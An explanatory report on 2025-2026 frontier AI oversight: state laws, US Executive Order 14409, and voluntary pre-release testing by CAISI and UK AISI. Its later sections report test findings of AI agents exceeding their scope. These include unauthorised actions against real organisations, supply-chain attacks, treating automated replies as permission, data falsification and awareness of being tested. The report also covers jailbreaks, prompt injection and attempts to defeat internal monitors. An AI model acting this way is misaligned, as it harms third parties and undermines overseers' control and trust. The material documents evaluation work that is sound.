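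The amended version drops the ban and a duty to commission annual audits, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the entire earlier article and replaces it with a new one. The maximum penalty also fell, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

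Even the deleted ban would not have been a veto in the sense used here. A developer would have judged whether the risk was unreasonable, released the model and then defended that judgement if the attorney general sued. But a court could have ruled a release unlawful because the model was too dangerous. Under the amended law, the state must instead show that the developer broke its own framework, misled people or failed to file something.

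New York's law requires large frontier developers to register, but it sets no safety test that a model must pass. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The regulator can write further rules on reporting and publication, but that power does not extend to approving models.

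Illinois enacted the third of these laws on 6 July 2026. It went further than the other two by requiring annual independent audits, but the auditors check whether a company follows the rules and do not decide whether a model may launch (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state also barred its cities and counties from making their own AI rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

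The state laws may not last in this form. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI regulation, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. Until Congress or a court acts, companies still have to comply with the state laws.

### Washington's turn in spring 2026

For a few weeks in May 2026, the Trump administration seemed to be moving towards requiring government approval before a model's release. Officials were worried about the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying a process for future models. According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he wanted companies to release them after they had "been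 proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

The May draft that Trump turned down proposed a voluntary framework, though press accounts disagree about this. PPC Land (2026) quotes the seven-page text, obtained by Politico, under which developers could give the government access to a model for "up to 90 days" before releasing it to trusted partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), two law professors who worked from the leaked draft, also read it as voluntary in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, and several sources told CyberScoop the same. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* instead describes the draft as a mandatory 90-day review that became voluntary after companies objected.

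The draft did not make review mandatory, and it already contained, word for word, the disclaimer that became section 3(c) of the final order. The final order shortened the maximum review period from 90 days to 30.

Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the Trump-supporting right had urged the president to make testing compulsory. The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* describes disagreement within the administration as well. Hassett's comparison with drugs may reflect one side of that disagreement, but it does not describe the draft that reached the president. Tech Policy Press observed that the draft's only strong provision concerned criminal enforcement against people who use AI to break into computers. The draft required nothing of the companies that build the models.

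#### What section 3(c) does

Section 3(c) disclaims licensing, preclearance and permitting, all of which would require a developer to get the government's permission to operate as a company or to release a particular model. The clause covers the development of new models as well as their publication, release and distribution, so officials cannot use the order to require permission to develop a model either.

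The order's legal effect is narrower than its language might suggest. Section 5 of the text in the Federal Register preserves officials' powers under other laws, so the order did not prevent the government from using export controls against two Anthropic models the same month. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under section 3(c) alone. A president can also revoke an executive order at any time, as Trump did with Biden's.

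On the day the order was signed, the White House posted, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", according to Fortune (2026).

### The reasons, stated and inferred

People explain this outcome in several ways, and the evidence for each is uneven.

**Competition with China** is the best-documented motive in Washington. On 21 May, Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead. The scheme was voluntary, so he would presumably have objected more strongly to a compulsory one. The signed order also opposes "overly burdensome regulation" in general. It is unclear why 30 days were acceptable when 90 were not, since Trump said only that he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft.

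**The speed of development** is a documented reason in California. Newsom wrote in his veto message that ways of handling catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving", and he doubted that a fixed threshold of cost and computing power would cover the models that mattered. In the federal debate, the point comes mostly from commentators. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, accept that a company that took part in a 90-day review would release its model later than one that didn't.

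The explanation that **government lacks the expertise** to approve models comes from outside commentators, and nobody who made these decisions is on record as giving it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months, and Frazier and Rozenshtein call it an open question whether CAISI could keep up. A lack of expertise is a plausible obstacle to an approval regime, but there is no sign that it influenced Trump or Newsom.

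Another explanation from commentators is **free speech**. American courts are deeply suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish, and models produce text and images. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued in July that an approval agency could punish companies that were out of political favour, and that the danger was greater for a product used for expression. Cato made this argument six weeks after Trump signed the order, so it is not evidence of why he signed it. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as protected speech.

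**Industry lobbying** certainly took place, but its effect is harder to establish. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes strong resistance to SB 1047 in Silicon Valley, including from OpenAI, but Newsom did not give that as a reason for his veto. The evidence links lobbying to the decision more directly in Trump's case. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, telephoned him on the morning of the planned signing, and an unnamed official told reporters that the call had "derailed" the order. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review would turn into licensing. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the order and that OpenAI supported it.

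The Next Web calls the industry's objections decisive. The timing supports that explanation for the postponement and perhaps for the shorter window. The objections do not explain the absence of a federal veto, because the draft had already disclaimed one before Sacks called.

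## How do government institutes get to test a model before release, and on whose terms?

The US and UK government institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, can test a frontier model before release only if the developer hands it over. Both rely on voluntary agreements, and the developer controls most of the practical terms. In 2026 the US government added a separate review led by national security agencies, but by mid-October it had not published the rules for it.

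### The agreements with developers

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the memoranda set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies.

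The agreements continued under the Trump administration, which renamed the institute in 2025. By May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their terms to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

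On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before release, further assessments afterwards and joint research. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The announcement did not name Meta.

A company can leave these arrangements at any time, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. CAISI cannot subpoena a model or ask a court to delay a launch. A developer that found something alarming in its own tests could legally withhold the model from CAISI and release it anyway.

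The Next Web argues that companies prefer voluntary testing to the laws that might replace it, since several draft bills would give CAISI permanent powers. In SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck suggested that companies have a commercial motive, because taking part makes them look responsible and stimulates demand for security products. These motives might not hold for a company that was in a hurry to launch and no longer feared legislation.

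UK AISI also has voluntary agreements, which for a long time gave it very good access. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister restated the policy of leaving most AI systems to existing regulators (Clark, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

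### From request to report

Outsiders often don't know that a new model is nearly ready, so a test depends on the developer telling the institute about the model and supplying a version of it. Government staff then examine what it can do and how easily they can get around its protections. At CAISI, specialists from other agencies may join in, and they give regular feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, which presumably lets officials ask questions that draw on secret information about weapons or hacking.

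CAISI then shares its findings with the developer and with others in government. It describes the result as "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to fix. This can work well. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made specific security improvements after CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested their systems.

Neither CAISI's 2026 announcement nor NIST's 2024 one includes the text of an agreement. The table lists who controls each term, as far as the announcements and later events show.

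| Term | Who controls it | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model | The developer | The 2024 memoranda covered "major new models", but the announcement did not define "major" |
| How early, and for how long | The developer | CAISI's agreements provide for access before public release, with no announced minimum period |
| Safeguards on or off | The developer | Developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed |
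| Internal documents | The developer | Neither American announcement promises the testers any |
| Confidentiality | The developer and the government, by negotiation | The terms are not public |
| Publication | The government, and possibly the developer | The administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing; UK AISI has published findings on a named Anthropic model |

Testers need a version of the model with safeguards to measure how much work it takes to get past them. They also need one without safeguards, because with only the protected version they might not know whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or the safeguards are blocking it.

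An institute that doesn't get the developer's own test results and training details also has to spend part of its limited time rediscovering what the developer already knows. The Congressional Research Service says companies taking part in the newer federal review may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also warns that collecting these details in government systems would make those systems more attractive to attackers.

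The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier American agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests. So customers and other researchers depended on what CAISI and the companies chose to publish.

### The framework under Executive Order 14409

The June 2026 order set up a second way for the government to get access to a model, under different officials. It gave three departments 60 days to design the arrangement: the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends secret networks; and Homeland Security, acting through CISA, which protects civilian computer networks. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, although its CAISI has more experience of testing these models than any other federal body. That role was added after the May draft, according to BGR's *Artificial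 Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm.

The order directs the departments to build a classified benchmark, a set of tests for comparing models' ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. Officials set a threshold on the benchmark, and the NSA director decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.

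The developer of a covered model can then offer it to the government for the 30 days before trusted partners receive it. BGR reports that some in the industry had wanted a 14-day limit. The order calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure rules, protection of the company's intellectual property and precautions against leaks by insiders.

The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. The purpose is partly defensive. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a bank or a water company fix them before attackers have a comparable tool. Because the government helps choose the partners, it has some influence over who gets this head start.

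The benchmark covers only cyber ability, so the framework would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was no better at hacking than older models. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements. The published order also has no procedure for a model that alarms the reviewers.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, so secrecy law alone does not explain why the public cannot read it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed basic points that remained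 unclear in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

### What critics want to know

The AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy accepts that governments have good reason to examine models with advanced hacking abilities. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she objects mainly to the lack of known rules. Without them, she argues, a company can't tell whether officials are applying a standard or using their discretion.

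De Mooy wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review but keep the tests themselves secret. Export-control law has worked this way for decades. Officials published the encryption strength or processor speed that brought a product under the rules, so companies could work out whether their products were covered, but kept their assessment methods classified.

Officials could reply that a developer who knows the threshold can train a model to score just below it. The order also lets developers ask whether a model qualifies, which gives a company in regular contact with the government much of the predictability De Mooy wants. A smaller developer without those contacts has less information, and customers cannot tell whether a model has been reviewed.

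The order does not specify when the 30 days start, whether officials can extend them or what happens when they run out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 release shows why this matters. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June 2026. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the company instead began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

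OpenAI's twelve-day wait took place before officials had finished the framework, but the order would not have limited it anyway. The order's 30 days come before a model goes to trusted partners, while OpenAI's wait came between the partners' access and the public launch. De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum wait, after which the company may release the model unless the government names a legal power to stop it and explains why. Companies are already formally free to do this, because taking part is voluntary, but a published deadline would make it easier to release a model without seeming to defy the White House.

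De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 partner organisations have early access, and the government has published no criteria for choosing them. University researchers, small firms and civil society groups are poorly placed to negotiate for access.

The order provides no appeal for a developer that disagrees with the NSA director. De Mooy proposes written reasons, with secret details removed, and a review by a different government authority. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

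The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, goes further and calls the arrangement licensing in all but name. It notes that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 only two weeks after the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline. On this view, OpenAI knew what might happen if it refused. The think tank also worries that a president could use secret approvals to favour one company or political party, though it doesn't claim this has happened.

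The GPT-5.6 case supports part of this argument. Sam Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news", so the request changed what OpenAI did. It is harder to show that OpenAI acted out of fear, because it may instead have wanted to stay on good terms with a large customer or thought that the government had a point. A developer that refused such a request and released its model anyway would provide a clearer test. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported around the start of October that Google described its cooperation as voluntary when it gave the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon.

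### How Britain's access came into doubt

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI first. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which was based on Financial Times reporting. American organisations did get access. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies.

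The institute had not lost access to every American developer, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier. Its director, Henry de Zoete, made the same point when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He also wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model" when it released Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter, in which de Zoete described the institute as being in daily conversation with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

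De Zoete's explanation makes the decision look less like a judgement about his institute, since Anthropic had excluded every foreign organisation. But it also means that Anthropic treated UK AISI like any other organisation outside the United States, despite having worked with it for three years.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Both companies declined to comment.

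A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Britain can still test a model before release if the American review ends early enough, but this is much harder when the company is ready to launch as soon as the review ends. OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. An institute that gets a model only after launch can still look for problems, but the developer can't fix them before customers start using the model.

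Anthropic has not explained its reasons for the decision on Mythos 5.1, and it is unclear whether the White House was behind it. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the American request, and Anthropic mentioned in its announcement working with the US government to extend access to international partners. This suggests the government had some influence.

The published text of Executive Order 14409 does not mention foreign governments. If the United States has a standing rule that its own officials test models first, the rule is either in the unpublished framework, which British ministers cannot read, or informal, which leaves them no text to rely on.

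In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", but named only one, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express reports that, after talks with the Americans, he was very confident the institute would be able to test the newest models. He said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

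Narayan's statement shows that the institute was testing at least one leading American model again within weeks of the September reports. It does not establish whether OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in the reported request, had resumed sending models before release.

In 2024 the American institute planned to work closely with the British one in giving feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic. Two years later the White House was reportedly asking both companies to keep models from the British until Americans had finished with them. As far as the reporting shows, UK AISI's work did not cause the change. Its access depended on relations between Washington and the companies, and the British government had no legal power to restore it.

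### CAISI's leadership and independence

CAISI, by contrast, kept its access to models but lost much of its leadership and its ability to tell the public what it found.

In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. He had given up his stake in Anthropic and moved across the country to take the job. According to SecureWorld, White House officials forced him out after four days because they were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. When the Associated Press reported on the centre in November, the head of the centre's parent institute was also its acting director.

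Burns's removal points to a difficulty in staffing any such body, because people who know how to test frontier models have often worked at the companies that build them. If a past job at one of those companies can end an appointment, the government has fewer qualified people to choose from, and people who would have to give up valuable shares may not risk applying.

The Associated Press also reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

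Critics told the news agency that political officials might alter or play down findings to suit the technology industry, though the article gives no example of this happening. Others thought a closer connection to the president could raise the centre's profile and perhaps bring it more money. Both could be right, since a tester might gain influence over the government's decisions while becoming less useful to everyone outside it. The end of public reports makes the critics' concern harder to check, because other researchers can no longer compare CAISI's results with their own and notice if something is missing. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

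UK AISI publishes more, but it too has been slow to respond to legislators. In a letter of 7 September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July for a meeting with the institute and received confirmation only that week.

### Money and staff

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press, which would put the British budget at around $80 million. The article cites no budget document for either institute, so the ratio is best treated as approximate. The ratio is consistent with Bloomberg's description of UK AISI, quoted by Stan, as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

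Staff numbers are less certain. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that CAISI had "fewer than 200 staff". If it had close to 200, its $10 million a year would come to about $50,000 per person before any computing costs, which is too little for specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. Either the real number is much lower or other budgets pay for many of the staff. The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny", which makes the lower number more likely. These figures are too uncertain to support a comparison of the two institutes by headcount.

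The gap in funding helps explain why the dispute over British access also matters to American developers. The two institutes tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems together in 2025, and a company that sends its model only to CAISI loses the help of the better-funded British team. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The June order added no money because it relies on funds that Congress has already approved. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for building the new benchmark.

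## What has outside testing found, and what did developers change because of it?

Developers have fixed security flaws and strengthened weak safeguards that outside testers found. The testers have also published their own measurements of what models can do. But no published case shows an outside test by itself preventing a release.

Companies have credited outside testers by name for specific fixes, but they have mostly cited their own tests when deciding who may use a model.

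### The repairs of 2025

The best-documented repair was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access to the product helped CAISI's staff understand how it was built. They later attacked the released version.

CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was using and to impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found a way past those protections by also manipulating the agent. Their demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of the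 company's post.

CAISI could find this problem because it tested the whole product. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with a weakness in how the AI agent handled instructions, so a test of the model alone would have missed the software flaws. OpenAI repaired the flaws after release, so early access had not kept them from reaching customers. But because OpenAI runs the product on its own machines, it could fix it for everyone at once.

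From May 2025, UK AISI staff worked with OpenAI to try to get past the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. According to BrainAI Pro, the testers followed a weekly routine and had tools that the public could not use. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so some of this work took place while OpenAI could still change the safeguards before launch. OpenAI says the work led to stronger protection for widely used products.

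Anthropic gave both institutes access to its systems "at various stages of model development", according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the testers also received internal security information, non-public configurations, and data about Anthropic's classifiers. They used these while trying to get around early versions of Anthropic's defences, which the company changed partly because of what they found.

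The companies and institutes behind these accounts published them within a day or so of each other in September 2025, and all had reasons to present their partnership as a success. Still, a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own product, and OpenAI's description of the ChatGPT Agent problem is specific enough to be credible. It is harder to judge how much stronger the safeguards became, because "informed changes" could describe a redesign or a minor adjustment.

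Developers also have to repeat this kind of repair. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems.

### UK AISI's simulated networks

UK AISI's best-known results show what models can do when told to attack a computer network. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole intrusion without touching a real system.

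One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish the attack. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported on Anthropic's model. The testers had early access to the model, told it to attack, and let it process up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each attempt.

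Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, UK AISI tested a later saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

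With only ten attempts each, chance could easily explain the gap between two successes and three, and might explain the rise from three to six. The first complete run on each range is firmer evidence, because it shows that a model can finish the attack. UK AISI's separate measurements of shorter tasks also point to rapid progress. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

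There is no visible sign that these tests changed Anthropic's plans for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already chosen a restricted release because of its own concerns about hacking. The tests gave everyone else a way to check Anthropic's warnings, which a sceptic could otherwise have dismissed as marketing for a powerful product. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that UK AISI had run the same tests of hacking skill since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with older models.

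The results did change the institute's own work. UK AISI concluded that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, so it spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it.

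UK AISI reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended.

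The result was published almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, too late to affect that launch. Its visible effect was that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's design, told organisations that attackers might target to reassess their risks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says organisations should find and fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. A government that can't stop a release can still use a test result to issue such warnings, but the cost of acting on them falls on hospitals, councils and businesses instead of the developer.

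### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

The network tests show how well a model attacks when told to. UK AISI has also studied what models do when an attack would go beyond their instructions.

This work followed an incident in the institute's testing in the summer of 2026. The institute had given several models a hacking challenge inside a simulated network, with an internet connection so they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was an attempt to slip harmful code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

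According to OpenAI, UK AISI had not told the agents clearly how they could use the internet, and the institute accepted that this might have contributed. By October the institute had published an account of security changes to its own evaluations.

UK AISI built a new test for GPT-6 Astra to see whether the model would leave its assigned targets and carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's programs rely on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers gave the model a difficult hacking task on which earlier attempts had failed, in a setting where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Nothing in the test could reach the real internet, and other AI models simulated everything Astra tried to contact.

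The institute tested Astra before its public release, with the classifiers that normally block hacking switched off. Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

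OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure of 12% (60 of 499 runs) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits. The 12% and 29.2% figures may come from different versions of the test or different ways of counting, so they may not be comparable. Instructions that ruled out the internet more explicitly reduced the number to 2 of 500 runs, but did not eliminate the behaviour.

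In UK AISI's simulation, Astra went outside its authorised scope more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters because OpenAI's own tests had the opposite result. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. On that evidence, OpenAI could reasonably call Astra better at staying within scope.

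Both results can be right, since the tests used different situations and Astra may have behaved differently when it suspected a simulation. But a customer who had seen only OpenAI's comparison would have had too favourable a picture. OpenAI deserves some credit for including UK AISI's findings about Astra in the system card on release day, 3 September. But the card's section on the test has no figures for the older models, and UK AISI's comparison with them became public only when it published its own report 25 days later.

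OpenAI knew of the finding when it released Astra. It also added a system that monitors customers' use of the model for misbehaviour whenever the model can use tools. That system could catch an attack like the ones in the simulation, but OpenAI attributes its new safeguards to its experience of using Astra internally, not to UK AISI's test. Help Net Security reports that UK AISI described OpenAI's standard safeguards as designed to block this behaviour and thought that isolation and monitoring might also be needed. No published account attributes any of these protections to the finding.

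UK AISI also tested how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning before it answers. Developers read this reasoning, called the chain of thought, to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra could do much more without it than earlier models could, and cited UK AISI evaluations suggesting that the length of task a model could complete this way had grown roughly tenfold. OpenAI says it has no plans to offer customers a version with the reasoning switched off, but does not say whether UK AISI's evaluations influenced that choice.

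Apollo Research, a private group that studies deception by AI systems, also tested a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought on two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo warned against taking much comfort from the low rate because the testing period was short and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

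The security company Gray Swan tested whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material could redirect Astra. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is more persuasive than OpenAI's own figures because Gray Swan collected the attacks.

### Testing the company as well as the model

All these testers mainly examined a model or a product. Some risks depend on how a company supervises the models its own staff use, and an outsider can't learn much about that by sending questions to a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, drew on more than model access to assess these risks.

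METR had already gone further at Anthropic, where one of its staff spent three weeks inside the company in March 2026, trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The assessment found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. Because it was not tied to a launch, Anthropic could act on the findings without postponing one.

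METR carried out its second assessment with the research organisation Redwood Research at OpenAI in July and August 2026, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The evaluators worked on site for six days. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The assessment produced an outside account of the break-in, which it could not have prevented.

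Both exercises were small. At Anthropic, one person had three weeks to examine part of one system, and at OpenAI, a team had less than a week to investigate a large incident. The testers still found things they would probably have missed with the usual kind of access. UK AISI has started similar work and in July 2026 published early lessons from attacking frontier companies' internal monitors.

### What changed, and how strong the link is

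The table sorts the documented effects by kind. The last column matters because a company may test a model, receive an outside report and tighten its safeguards in the same month without the report causing the change.

| Kind of effect | Clearest case | Evidence that outside testing caused it |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw repaired | OpenAI fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 | Strong: OpenAI credits CAISI with finding them |
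| A safeguard strengthened | OpenAI and Anthropic improved their protections against misuse in 2025 | Good: both companies credit the institutes, but the size of the improvement is unclear |
| Access narrowed | OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities in September 2026 | Weak: OpenAI mainly cites its own tests |
| A public record created | UK AISI published results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Astra | Strong: the institute did the tests and published them |
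| No visible change | OpenAI released Astra after UK AISI found unrequested attacks in simulation | No published account links the finding to a new safeguard or a delay |

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It based this on recent internal evaluations "in addition to expert assessments" (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, when Fortune (2026) reported the limits on Astra's release, it gave the example of a test that OpenAI had built and run itself. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether the experts included outsiders.

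The strongest links in the table involve faults that a company could correct without giving up a launch. This is partly how testing ought to work. If a developer can fix a flaw in a day, it has no reason to withdraw the product, and whether a release was blocked is a poor measure of the tester's value. The Astra result is a harder case because UK AISI had found a tendency in the model itself, which more training might reduce but nobody could fix quickly. OpenAI relied on other layers of protection to contain it.

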